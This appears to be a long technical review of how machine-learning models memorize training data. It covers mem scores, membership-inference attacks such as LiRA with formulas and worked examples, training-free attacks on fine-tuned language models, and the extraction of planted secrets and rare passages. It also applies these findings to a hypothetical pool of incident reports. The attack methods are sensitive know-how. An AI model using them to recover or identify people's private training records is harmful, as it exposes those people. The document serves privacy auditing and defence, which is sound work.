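This is direct evidence that models memorize rare text most, but it comes from one very small model. The paper gives two sizes for its training set, 65,536 and 260,000 sequences. Only the larger seems consistent with a model filled to capacity, since 65,536 short English passages contain far less than 72 million bits. If the model trained for as many steps as the models trained on random sequences, it saw each passage thousands of times, while developers often train large language models on most of their data only once. Morris and colleagues caution that their results may not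 carry over to other datasets or designs.

Japanese text in an English dataset is also extremely rare, but in its wording, whereas the singletons in the pool are rare in the events they describe. The plastic-sheet report may consist entirely of common words, while a report of a routine valve leak could be in Portuguese or full of serial numbers. On this evidence, a language model trained on the full accounts would memorize more of the valve report, even though the plastic-sheet report contributes more to the model's competence.

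The link between rare words and memorization also appears at a larger scale. Hayes and colleagues attacked a 140-million-parameter model that had seen each of its training texts once. The texts whose presence in the training data was easiest to detect had rarer words, as measured by average TF-IDF score, and more tokens outside the model's vocabulary. They also tended to be longer and to come late in training, so rarity is only one of several reasons a text may be easy to detect. Training on each text once is much closer to ordinary practice than making thousands of passes through a small dataset, though the model is tiny by current standards.

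### Are hard examples memorized by definition?

The first term of the mem score is the chance that a classifier gets an image right when that image is in its training set. If the classifier fits nearly all of its training data, this term is close to 1 for almost every image. The score is then roughly one minus the chance of getting the image right after training on only the other images, as Feldman and Zhang acknowledge. So the claim that "models memorize the examples that are hardest to predict" is close to a restatement of the definition.

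Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, go further and argue that the score measures an image's uniqueness, or how well the network generalizes to it, instead of memorization. Two similar images, for example, each score low even when the network has memorized both. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) measures this effect in language models. When researchers planted near-duplicates of some training records, those records had on average a third as much influence on their own predictions as unique records did. The remaining influence was spread over the similar records.

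To measure memorization without this problem, Becker and colleagues assigned each training image a second, random label and trained an extra output layer to predict that label from the network's internal representation of the image. The random labels did not affect the training of the network itself. Because these labels are unrelated to the images' content, the extra layer can predict them only if the representation contains something specific to each image. On CIFAR-100, success at this task had almost no correlation with the mem score (r = 0.08). Repeated measurements with random labels agreed closely with one another (r ≈ 0.9), so random error doesn't explain the mismatch. Networks evidently retain information specific to many ordinary images, even when they could have learned the labels from other images.

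A high mem score also does not correspond to every notion of a hard example. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) found no correlation on CIFAR-100 between mem scores and three other scores of a training example's importance or difficulty. However, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues observed in *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* that networks learn highly memorized examples later in training, and they used this to build a substitute for the mem score that takes little compute.

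Several of the findings are discoveries about the data that don't follow from the definition. A mislabelled image is hard to predict and gets a high mem score, but the definition doesn't require any memorized image to help with new ones. The drop from 72.1% to 45.4% on related test images is therefore informative. The low score of the hardest documents is too, since a measure of difficulty alone would have ranked them highest.

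A remaining weakness of the image experiments is that Feldman and Zhang inferred rarity from the scores and from looking at pictures, and never counted how often each kind of image occurs. Studies that fix or measure rarity separately fill part of this gap. The TF-IDF scores for text depend only on word counts, although a text full of rare words also has more bits to memorize. Zhou and colleagues computed memorization scores for all instances of a digit that was rare in their training data, using 100 models that were each trained on 80% of the examples. The ten instances with the highest scores all appeared exactly once in the full training set. But the scores varied widely, with a mean of 2.4, a standard deviation of 7.5 and a maximum of 80 (in units of loss), so being rare did not guarantee that an example had much effect.

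### What happens when a network can't memorize

Becker and colleagues also used their random labels to suppress memorization. They penalized the network whenever the extra layer predicted a random label correctly, which pushed it towards features that many images share. On the full ImageNet, this raised accuracy on new images by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, even a weak penalty lowered accuracy.

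Differences between the two interventions may explain why the ImageNet result seems to conflict with the 3.4-point drop that Feldman and Zhang found when they removed memorized photographs. Removing a photograph takes away everything the network could learn from it, including features it shares with other photographs, while the penalty leaves it in the training set. The penalty also moved some of the memorization into earlier layers of the network instead of eliminating it.

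Becker and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the number of examples. ImageNet has about 1,300 images per class, which is often enough for the shared features to be the right ones. With fewer images, the shared features may be accidental, and a new image is more likely to resemble one particular training image. Two further experiments support this explanation. When they trained on smaller random portions of ImageNet, the penalty stopped helping. On ImageNet-LT, a version in which many classes have been cut to a few images, networks trained with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images. That penalty was ten times as strong as the one that worked best on the full dataset, so a milder one might have done less damage. Part of the loss on CIFAR-100 also comes from near-copies of training images in the test set, since the penalty did less harm on a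 version of the dataset without them.

A model can also memorize rare examples because it has learned the wrong rule. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) describes experiments on Waterbirds, a dataset of images of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds, in which the background usually matches the bird. A network can classify most of the images by their background and memorize the exceptions. Training methods that reduced each image's influence on the network's prediction for that image, especially for unusual combinations of bird and background, also improved accuracy on those combinations.

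*Example: in the pool, nearly all stalled pumps at coastal plants call for a switch to the backup supply, and nearly all those at inland plants call for a shutdown. The real reason is the type of pump. A model that goes by location will get most records right and memorize the few coastal plants with inland-type pumps. Those records will have high mem scores, but the model will still give the wrong response the next time a coastal plant installs such a pump.*

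## Are outliers the easiest records to identify by membership inference?

In image classifiers, the easiest training images to identify are usually unusual or mislabelled, if the model has fit them. The pattern is weaker in language models. After a single training pass over a huge collection of text, even the strongest attack identifies almost no training texts with confidence. If developers fine-tune a model on a small dataset, an attack may identify ordinary and difficult texts about equally well.

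Research on these attacks generally uses "outlier" in its looser sense, for any record that is hard to predict from the rest of the data, so the term covers both the plastic-sheet record and the aircraft record.

### How the likelihood-ratio attack works

The simple loss attack applies one cut-off to every record, so it mistakes easy records for training records. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) avoided this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* with the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which compares the model's loss on each record with the losses on that same record from other models trained with and without it.

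The attacker first trains many reference models on random halves of a dataset that resembles the target model's, so about half of the models include the record in question. Each model gives the record's correct label a probability p. These probabilities crowd together near 0 and 1, so the attacker converts them to a scale without limits:

confidence = log(p / (1 − p))

On this scale the results roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the models trained with the record and another to the models trained without it. The last step is to query the target model and compare the heights of the two curves at its reading:

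likelihood ratio = height of the "with" curve / height of the "without" curve

A ratio above 1 favours membership. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, when both distributions are known, no test finds more members at the same false-positive rate than a cut-off on this ratio. LiRA only approximates this test, because it reduces each model to a single number and has to estimate both distributions.

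The bell curves also let an attacker set very low false-positive rates with fewer models. An attacker who only counted how often the "without" models reached a given confidence would need about 1,000 of them to set a rate of 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues used 256 reference models in total for most of their tests.

*Example: all the curves have a standard deviation of 1. For a routine pump failure, the "with" models average 6 and the "without" models 5.5 (probabilities of 99.8% and 99.6%). The pool's model gives a reading of 6, so the ratio is exp(0.5²/2), or about 1.13. For an outlier, the averages are 4 and −1 (98% and 27%). The pool's model gives a reading of 4, so the ratio is exp(5²/2), or about 270,000.*

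The first ratio is almost no evidence of membership. The second would raise the estimated chance that the outlier was in the pool from one in 1,000 to over 99%. A simple loss attack would rank the two records in the wrong order, because the model is more confident about the pump failure.

The ratio depends on the gap between the averages relative to the spread of the curves. If the outlier's curves had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1, the same gap would give a ratio of only 1.65. An outlier that a model learns in only some training runs is therefore much harder to identify than one it learns every time.

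### Why average accuracy hides the danger to a few records

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack on records like those in the example would find 97% of the outliers and 0.5% of the pump failures. Suppose 1% of the pool's 50,000 records are like the outlier and the rest are like the pump failure. On an even mix of members and non-members, the attack's best average accuracy is 60.3%, compared with 59.9% if there were no outliers. The 500 almost completely exposed records therefore raise the average by less than half a percentage point.

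Average accuracy also proved misleading in practice when Carlini and colleagues ran the simple loss attack on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained the classifier on 25,000 images and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The attack was right about 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rates as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time, and it could reliably identify only non-members.

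LiRA did much better in the same setting, as did an older attack by Long and colleagues that makes confident guesses only about outliers. The outliers in this test were the 10% of images farthest from their nearest neighbour.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 (2021 results) | Average accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loss attack | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Outlier-only attack | 53.5% | 2.2% |
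| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The outlier-only attack has the worst average of the three, but it finds members that the simple loss attack can't. LiRA's 8.4% is about 2,100 of the 25,000 training images, with about 25 false positives. On CIFAR-100, where the classifier was less accurate on new images, LiRA found 27.6% of the training images.

These figures assume that half of the candidates are members. If only one candidate in 100 were, fewer than half of LiRA's accusations on CIFAR-10 would be correct. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* argues that an attack is a real privacy threat only if its accusations are almost always right. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) tested LiRA with fewer members among the candidates and found that its precision fell sharply from near-perfect for models that generalize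 well. Measures against overfitting, or starting from a model pretrained on other data, also removed much of LiRA's advantage without making the model less useful. Carlini and colleagues had already used several such measures, so the 8.4% doesn't come from careless training, but better training can evidently reduce it.

### Which images are the most exposed?

To test whether outliers are easier to identify, Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. They then measured how far apart LiRA's two curves were for each added image:

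d = |average with − average without| / (standard deviation with + standard deviation without)

In the earlier example, d is 0.25 for the pump failure and 2.5 for the outlier. The researchers repeated the test with different kinds of added image. From least to most exposed, the groups were:

- ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with values close to zero
- correctly labelled images of the same ten classes from another collection
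- images of unrelated classes from CIFAR-100, with random labels
- ordinary CIFAR-10 images with random labels

Unfamiliar images were easier to identify than ordinary ones, which supports the claim about outliers. But the most exposed images had ordinary content and were strange only in their labels. If the pool's model behaved the same way, the valve leak misfiled under "call the fire service" could be easier to identify than the plastic-sheet record. The model learns a different label from thousands of other leaks, so it is confident in the wrong one only if it trained on the misfiled record. It may predict the right response to the plastic-sheet record without having trained on it, because it can learn that response from other pump failures.

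An outlier is exposed only if the model fits it. Carlini and colleagues distinguish how badly a model does on an image without training on it from how well it does after training on it. An image that the model gets wrong in both cases gives little evidence of membership. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) similarly describes LiRA's targets as records that have a low loss after training but would have had a high loss if the model had not seen them.

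*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) examined classifiers that were not overfitted and found that the images still vulnerable to membership inference lay mostly at the edges of their class in the network's internal representation. The paper suggests that clear images with unusual features are the most vulnerable, while noisy or unclear ones may resist attack, which might explain why some strange images do. But it also describes some of its vulnerable examples, including a cat behind a red net and a tiny bird in a blue sky, as noisy and unclear. The finding about the edges of classes is therefore more convincing than the distinction between clear and noisy images.

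Chance also affects which records are exposed. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that the set of records above a very strict cut-off changed considerably between runs. The overall ranking was still meaningful, and most of the instability was at the very top. The bottom of a ranking seems to be more stable. *Discard the Dross and Select the Essential* (2026) ranked samples by expected vulnerability before attacking the target model. When it repeated the ranking four times, 88% of the 20,000 lowest-ranked samples were the same each time. On the lowest-ranked 40%, LiRA had an AUC of about 0.51, almost the same as guessing. It may therefore be easier to identify the records that are safe from these attacks than the few that are most exposed.

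### Are small groups more exposed?

Studies of groups can measure rarity directly by counting the records in each group. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, did this with six public datasets about people and one artificial dataset. They divided each dataset into four groups by a protected attribute (age, sex or race) and the outcome the model had to predict.

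| Dataset | Records | Attribute used for the groups |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | age or sex |
| Artificial data | 2,500 | artificial attribute |
| COMPAS (criminal justice) | 6,172 | race or gender |
| MEPS 19 (medical spending) | 15,830 | race |
| Law School Admissions | 20,798 | race or gender |
| Law School GPA | 22,342 | race |
| Bank Marketing | 30,448 | age |

In one study, researchers attacked decision trees, random forests and neural networks with three methods, including a version of LiRA, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The smallest groups were consistently the most exposed, even after the researchers adjusted the models to treat the groups more fairly. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) cites earlier theoretical and experimental evidence that minorities and outliers are easier to identify.

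The artificial dataset shows how a small group becomes exposed to membership inference. Its smallest group has 50 records, about 2% of the data, while each of the two largest has about 1,000. In one set of runs, a decision tree correctly classified only 33% of new records from the smallest group, compared with 87% to 94% for the other three groups. If the tree fits its training records from the smallest group much better, an attacker can use the difference to tell members from non-members.

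Suleymanov and colleagues also derive how the effect depends on group size. For a record i in a group of n_g records, the change in the model's output on that record when it joins the training set is roughly:

Δᵢ ≈ (1 / n_g) × (a factor that depends on the record and its group)

Removing one record from a dataset of n normally shifts the model's parameters by an amount proportional to 1/n. But if some parameters matter only for one group and depend only on its n_g records, each of those records supplies 1/n_g of the information behind them, regardless of the dataset's total size. Other things being equal, a record in a group of 50 has 20 times as much effect as one in a group of 1,000. The derivation assumes a smooth model and small changes, so it fits decision trees poorly and is unreliable for groups of one record.

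Part of the measured pattern could come from the method. Two of the three attacks are scored on the same records used to choose their best cut-off. Even if members and non-members did not differ, the apparent success rate would be about 58% in a group with 25 of each, compared with 51% in a group with 1,000 of each. Averaging over 20 runs does not remove this bias. The bias shrinks quickly as groups grow, so it matters most for the artificial data and German Credit.

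The groups are also much coarser than the subpopulations in Feldman's theory, since two people of the same race with the same outcome may have little else in common. The audit's version of LiRA fits its curves to whole groups instead of individual records, so it could miss a single highly exposed record in a large group. The results are good evidence that exposure rises as groups get smaller, but they don't measure the exposure of a singleton.

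### Language models that read each text once

LiRA takes a lot of compute to run on language models because every reference model needs its own training run. To test how well it works on them, Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters each, on text from C4, a large collection of web pages. Each attack used 128 reference models, far more than most real attackers could train, so the results are closer to an upper limit on the risk than to the typical risk.

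In the main experiment, each model trained on its data once, with about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The AUC ranged from 0.547, for a model with 489 million parameters, to 0.699, for one with 85 million. It showed no steady trend with size, and the largest model scored 0.553. But when every model trained on the same 8.3 million texts, the larger ones were easier to attack. The AUC can exceed 0.7 even after one pass, since a model with 140 million parameters reached 0.753 when trained on only about a million texts.

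Repeated passes had a much larger effect. For a 140-million-parameter model trained on seven million texts, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. With 524,000 texts, it was 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two, 0.944 after three and close to 1 after 13. The pool has only 50,000 records, and its managers might well train on them several times.

Additional training passes raised the AUC, making texts easier to identify on average, but did not always increase the number identified with high confidence. At very low false-positive rates, LiRA sometimes found fewer members after later passes than after earlier ones.

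Even the texts most vulnerable to membership inference, which tended to be long and rich in rare words, were hard to identify with certainty after a single training pass. Among about seven million members and as many non-members, the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores included 713 members. At that cut-off, the attack found about one member in 10,000, and 29% of the texts it flagged were non-members.

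The results for individual texts were also unstable. Hayes and colleagues attacked 64 models for each text and measured how likely the attack was to recognize the text as a member. This probability averaged 0.54 across texts, with a typical standard deviation of 0.14 across models. For many texts, correct classification could therefore depend on the order of training and the choice of target model.

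These 713 members are the texts that the researchers could detect but not practically extract, even when they gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and looked only for the next 50. Across the 1,000 texts, the membership score did not correlate with ease of extraction.

### Fine-tuned models are easier to attack

Fine-tuning usually involves several passes over a small dataset, conditions that raised the AUC in Hayes and colleagues' experiments. An attacker often has another advantage because the original model, before fine-tuning, may be public. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, used that model as their only reference model, so their attack needs no training.

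The attack considers only the positions in a text where the fine-tuned model's top guess for the next token is wrong. At each of them, it compares the log-probability of the correct token in the fine-tuned model with that in the original one:

score = total of the increases / total of the decreases

*Example: at the wrongly guessed tokens of one incident account, fine-tuning raised log-probabilities by a total of 12 and lowered them by a total of 3, so the score is 4. For an account that was not in the training data, the totals are 6 and 5, so the score is 1.2.*

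A model's wrong guesses are informative about membership because training changes predictions most where the model does badly. If the model already gives the correct token a high probability, there is little left to learn. Otherwise, training on the text raises that probability, often without making the token the top guess.

For the main tests, the researchers fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages and used another 10,000 as non-members. The table shows the share of members that the attack identified at a 1% false-positive rate on XSum, a collection of news articles. The researchers either adjusted all of a model's parameters or used LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

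| Model | All parameters | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

At the stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack still found 98.1% of the members in the fully fine-tuned Llama-2. Almost every passage is exposed in these models, so outliers can't be much easier to identify than other passages. LoRA greatly reduced the exposure, though part of the reduction may be because the models learned less from the data. The protection was weaker in larger models.

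In a smaller experiment with GPT-2-XL and 1,000 training examples, the attack identified 54% of the examples at a 1% false-positive rate after one pass over the data, and 90% after three. A single pass is therefore much riskier in fine-tuning than in training on millions of web pages.

In the same experiment, Ilić and colleagues divided the texts into quarters by how hard they were for the original model to predict. The AUC was 0.924 for the easiest quarter, 0.893 and 0.878 for the middle two, and 0.887 for the hardest. The hardest quarter should have had the highest AUC if difficult texts were much more exposed. The members that the attack missed were longer than average (430 tokens compared with 354), whereas Hayes and colleagues found that the most exposed texts tended to be long.

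These results weaken the case that outliers are always easiest to identify, but they don't refute it. A quarter of a news dataset is a large group, and even the hardest articles may resemble one another. The AUC for each quarter could also obscure a few extremely exposed texts. For the pool, the results suggest that fully fine-tuning a language model on the incident accounts could expose routine reports as well as rare ones. The pool's size of 50,000 records would offer little protection, since the attack weakened only gradually as the training set grew from 10,000 texts to 250,000. But the attacker would need the model's probabilities for the words of the accounts, which a model that returns only one of ten responses does not supply.

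### When targeting outliers does not help

The pool's managers might keep the model private and publish artificial incident reports it generated. An attacker would then have to look for traces of a real record in the published text. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, tested whether outliers are easier to identify in this situation. They used four datasets, three methods of generating text, and 32 measures of how similar a record is to the published text, such as the phrases they share.

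The researchers compared attacks on randomly chosen records with attacks on two high-risk groups: the most atypical records and those with rare labels. Without differential privacy, the best attacks identified 34% to 61% of the high-risk members at a false-positive rate below 5%. Yet targeting these groups gave the attacker little or no advantage over targeting random records, possibly because an attacker can detect a record only if the generator reproduces something of it, and generated text may favour common patterns over unusual ones.

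With differential privacy, the attacks became less successful overall, but the high-risk groups were now easier to identify than random records. A tenth of the records accounted for about 40% of the remaining exposure. Sun and colleagues could not predict which records these would be from any property of the records, including how atypical they were. The most exposed tenth changed from one release to the next, and records vulnerable with one method of generating text were not reliably vulnerable with another. The managers could therefore withhold only the strangest incidents and still publish text that exposed an ordinary one.

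## Are rare records also the easiest to extract word for word?

Usually they aren't. A language model is most likely to recite text that appears many times in its training data, such as licences and standard notices. It seldom recites a passage that occurs only once, but large datasets contain so many such passages that they can still make up a sizeable share of what an attacker recovers. A short unique detail, such as a name or number in an otherwise standard record, can be much easier to extract than a whole unusual account.

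Studies that look for training text in a model's output find that more copies mean more memorization. This seems to contradict the research on influence and membership inference, which often finds more memorization of rare text. For example, Zhang and colleagues found about 38,000 documents with near-copies among two million news documents, and those with more near-copies tended to have lower counterfactual memorization scores (a correlation of −0.39). Both findings can hold because extraction depends on how likely a model is to output a text, while counterfactual memorization measures how much training on that text changed the likelihood.

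### Why repeated text leaks

Xiong and colleagues survey the main findings on extraction. In one comparison, a model trained on data with duplicates generated ten times as many memorized tokens as a model trained on deduplicated data. Extraction grows faster than the number of copies, so a passage that appears ten times is more than ten times as likely to be extracted as one that appears once. Memorization also rises roughly with the logarithm of model size. Longer prompts make an exact continuation more likely because they narrow down which text should follow.

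Extra copies have a steep effect partly because a model must get every token right to reproduce a passage word for word. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it will reproduce a 50-token passage about once in 200 tries. At 0.99 per token, it will do so about 60% of the time. A few more copies can therefore turn a passage that almost never appears into one that usually does. Training on the same data several times has a similar effect, as does oversampling, which shows a model rare examples more often than they occur in the data.

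### Planted secrets

A correct completion may only mean that the words were easy to guess. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, ruled this out by planting random secrets, which they call canaries, in the training data. In one test, they picked nine random digits, added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a collection of financial news, and trained a small language model on it. They then ranked all one billion nine-digit numbers by the probability that the model gave to the sentence containing each one. The secret's *exposure* follows from its rank:

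exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the secret)

The planted number ranked first, with about 15 times the probability of the second-ranked number, which differed from it by one digit. Its exposure was therefore log₂(10⁹), or about 30 bits, the maximum for a nine-digit number. A rank of 1,000 would give an exposure of about 20, and an attacker who tried the candidates in order of rank would need 1,000 guesses, compared with an average of 500 million in random order. If a model has learned nothing about a secret, the rank is random and the median exposure is 1.

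Because the digits are random, only the planted sentence could have made the model assign them a higher likelihood than the other candidates. The other candidates therefore show roughly what likelihood a model trained without the secret would have assigned, so there is no need to train one. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses the same formula on fine-tuned models to detect slight increases in a secret's likelihood that don't show up in generated text.

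One copy was enough in the financial-news model, which had about 600,000 parameters and 5 megabytes of training data. But the model saw that copy again on every pass. When the researchers trained on a tenth of the data, the exposure was 3 after one pass and 8 after three. In a translation model with 100,000 training pairs, one copy made a secret about 1,000 times as likely as chance, and four copies were enough for complete memorization. The researchers also trained Smart Compose, Google's tool for finishing sentences in emails, on over a billion sequences. A secret that appeared in one of every billion sequences was not measurably memorized, and 10,000 copies of a secret raised its exposure only to about 10. The pool of 50,000 incident accounts is much closer in size to the two small datasets.

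Even a secret that ranks first may never appear in ordinary output. After "The random number is", the financial-news model's most probable next digit was 0, while the secret began with 2. Anyone who took the most probable digit at each step would have missed it. Carlini and colleagues recovered it with a search that keeps a list of partial numbers and always extends the most probable ones, which took about 100,000 queries. In repeated tests, this search always worked when the exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (Estimates can exceed the maximum of 30 because the researchers extrapolated from a fitted curve. A higher estimate means that the secret is further ahead of its rivals.)

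The researchers also ran the search on models they had trained on the emails of individual employees at Enron, the collapsed energy company, and recovered three of ten real social security and credit card numbers. They recovered a social security number with an exposure of 32 but not a credit card number with an exposure of 36. These exposures aren't comparable, because a 16-digit card number has far more possible values than a social security number, and its maximum exposure is about 53.

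### Level and change

The contradiction disappears once the likelihood of a text is split into two factors:

level = baseline × change

The *level* is the probability that the trained model outputs the text after a given prompt. The *baseline* is the same probability for a model trained on everything except this record. The *change* is the level divided by the baseline.

Extraction depends on how high a probability the model assigns to a text, whereas counterfactual memorization and the strongest membership attacks depend on how much training on the record changes that probability. Removing one copy of a repeated text barely lowers its probability, which stays high because the other copies remain. Rare text is often like the technician's badge number in the earlier example, where training raises the probability greatly but not enough for extraction. The invented figures below show four cases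 in the pool.

| Text | Baseline | Level | Change | Tries for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety notice printed in 4,000 records | 0.9 | 0.9 | × 1 | 2 |
| Full account of the plastic-sheet incident | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | × 10⁴⁰ | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Technician's name in a routine report | 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 | × 200,000 | 14 |
| Full text of another routine report | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻³⁹ | × 10 | 3 × 10³⁹ |

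The safety notice is the easiest text to extract, but it reveals nothing about any particular record. The plastic-sheet account has by far the largest change, so an attacker who already had a copy could probably tell that the operator had filed it, but someone without a copy could not get it by sampling. Hayes and colleagues found 713 real texts like this, which they could detect but not practically extract. The technician's name is the most serious leak of the four because it is both easy to extract and has a large change.

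Experiments on GPT-2 Small show a similar split between level and change. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, trained versions of the model under increasing pressure to memorize, using this loss:

loss = (1 − α) × standard loss + α × sharpened loss

The sharpened loss magnifies the gaps between the model's scores for possible next tokens, so the penalty is large wherever the correct token doesn't score clearly higher than the others. Raising α from 0 towards 1 gives this penalty more weight. The researchers sorted passages from the training data into three equal groups by how common their tokens were. They gave the model 32 tokens of each passage and measured its loss on the next 16.

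| Tokens in the passage | Loss at α = 0 | Loss at α = 0.8 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 32.4 | 27.2 | 5.2 |
| In between | 31.9 | 26.6 | 5.3 |
| Rare | 36.8 | 29.7 | 7.1 |

Predictions improved most for the passages with rare tokens, but those passages remained the hardest to predict. If the losses are natural-log totals over the 16 tokens, as they appear to be, the probability of a typical rare continuation rose about 1,200-fold, to only about one in 8 trillion, while that of a common one rose about 180-fold.

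Zhang and Emami conclude that frequent sequences are easier to memorize, but their comparison measured likelihood, not whether the model could recite the passages. "Rare" here refers to unusual tokens, so a passage in the rare group could have many copies in the training data. The group with the most common tokens didn't even have the lowest loss. There was also no comparison model trained without these passages, so some of the improvement may come from better prediction in general rather than memorization.

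### What counts as extraction?

A high probability of producing a text doesn't prove that a model memorized it. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a model can produce a phrase such as "Good morning" from general knowledge of the language. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore set two conditions for memorization in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. The model must give the text a higher probability than ordinary prediction can explain, judging by comparable text that it never saw. A realistic number of tries must also be almost certain to produce the text.

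They tested the first condition on OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from later articles. Given 50 tokens of a passage, the model produced the exact next ten for 7.5% of the older passages, but also for about 1.8% of the newer ones. Ordinary prediction could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. When they asked for the next 50 tokens, the rate was 0.74% for the older passages, and the model completed only one of the newer ones, which turned out to be in the training data.

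Near-copies make such comparisons difficult. A model may have learned a "new" article from an older page with almost the same wording, so Cooper and colleagues count a passage as unseen only if the training data contains no text similar enough to it.

Many passages that meet their first condition fail the second. They compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of the language model Llama 3.1 70B, with a later novel by the same author. Passages covering 68.5% of the older book had a higher probability than any passage original to the newer one. But at the lowest probability that passed this test, about 10⁻²¹, an attacker would need 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95% chance of extracting a passage, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 tries per second. Only 12.3% of the book was extractable within 100,000 tries, which requires a probability of about one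 in 33,000.

By this standard, the model in the invented table has probably memorized the plastic-sheet account, but the account can't be extracted by sampling. The safety notice can count as memorized because comparing it with unseen text in effect removes all 4,000 copies at once. Its change is only × 1 because no single copy is responsible for the memorization.

The number of tries can overstate the protection, since the search in *The Secret Sharer* found its target number with far fewer queries than trying every candidate. Cooper and colleagues allow for this by accepting any method that takes comparable effort. Exact matching can also miss a memorized text because of tiny numerical differences. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the passages that earlier researchers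 had listed as extractable from the same models, and they suspect that differences in hardware and software were the cause.

### Passages that occur only once

Some models also recite long passages that have no exact duplicate in their training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, generated text with three language models and searched each model's complete training data for matches. They wanted to know how often models recite both under attack and when nobody is trying to make them.

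One of the models, the 7-billion-parameter Comma, reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens of its training data in 17.7% of its outputs when given no prompt. The share was 13.6% when the prompt was the first 50 tokens of a training document, and 0.9% when it was an everyday sentence. The longest unprompted matches were mostly licences, code and template pages. But 6.6% of all unprompted outputs, and 5.1% of those prompted with training documents, contained a long passage whose first 50 tokens occur exactly once in the training data.

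This doesn't prove that Comma learned those passages from a single copy, because the search counted only exact copies. A licence that differed from others only in the company name would look unique. Barmina and colleagues raise this problem for another model they studied, OLMo 3, whose training data often contains almost identical documents next to each other. Only 0.4% of that model's outputs contained a long passage with a single exact copy, with or without a prompt. Near-copies could also have inflated Comma's figures.

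A stricter test is whether the model, given part of a training document, reproduces the next 50 tokens exactly. The table shows the results for Comma, with ten attempts per prompt.

| Exact copies in the training data | Documents tested | Attempts that gave the exact continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 938 | 0.9% |
| 2 to 9 | 36 | 1.1% |
| 10 or more | 26 | 48.5% |

A passage with ten or more copies was about 50 times as likely to be extracted as a passage with one, though the estimate for highly repeated passages is based on only 26 documents. But single-copy passages were so common in the sample that they accounted for about 40% of successful attempts. If the single-copy rate applied to the pool, one attempt on each of 50,000 unique accounts would recover about 450 passages. The actual rate could be much higher or lower, because fine-tuning on a small dataset differs from training on a huge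 one.

Eichin and colleagues studied how a model can retain a passage it has seen only a few times. They used Pythia, a family of models saved at many points in training. They compared memorized passages that had more than five copies with those that had five or fewer, and included groups of unmemorized passages with similar numbers of copies. At each saved version, they simulated a training step and measured whether it moved the model's parameters in a direction that made a given passage more likely.

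Training on other text tended to undo what the model had learned about the highly repeated passages, so the model needed further copies to relearn it. Such training had equally little effect on the memorized passages with few copies and on the unmemorized passages, so a lack of interference can't fully explain why the model memorized the former. Training on the passages themselves also had a stronger effect on the memorized ones. Unusual wording may contribute, since *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) found that rare tokens help to predict which passages a model will memorize despite few repetitions.

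The researchers selected only 32 passages for each group, based on whether the final model had memorized them. The experiment therefore helps explain why a model retains some rare passages, but it can't show what share of them a model will retain.

### A unique detail in a common template

Scores for whole documents can hide the most sensitive part of a record. Zhang and colleagues examined a website about US postal codes where each page has its own details, but so many of the tokens come from a shared template that the pages score very low.

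*Example: a routine pump report has 300 tokens, of which 297 are standard wording and three are a technician's name. Training on the report raises the model's accuracy on the name from 0% to 100% and changes nothing else. The report's memorization score is 3/300, or 0.01.*

Despite the low score, the name may be easy to extract because the model has to get only three tokens right. If it gives each a probability of 0.6, the full name comes out about one time in five. At the same probability per token, a 300-token account would come out in full about once in 10⁶⁶ tries.

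The template can also make the name harder to extract. In *The Secret Sharer*, only one number followed the planted phrase, but "Technician on duty:" might come before thousands of different names in the pool. An attacker would have to add details specific to that report to the prompt, such as the site and the date, which a journalist or a former colleague may well know.

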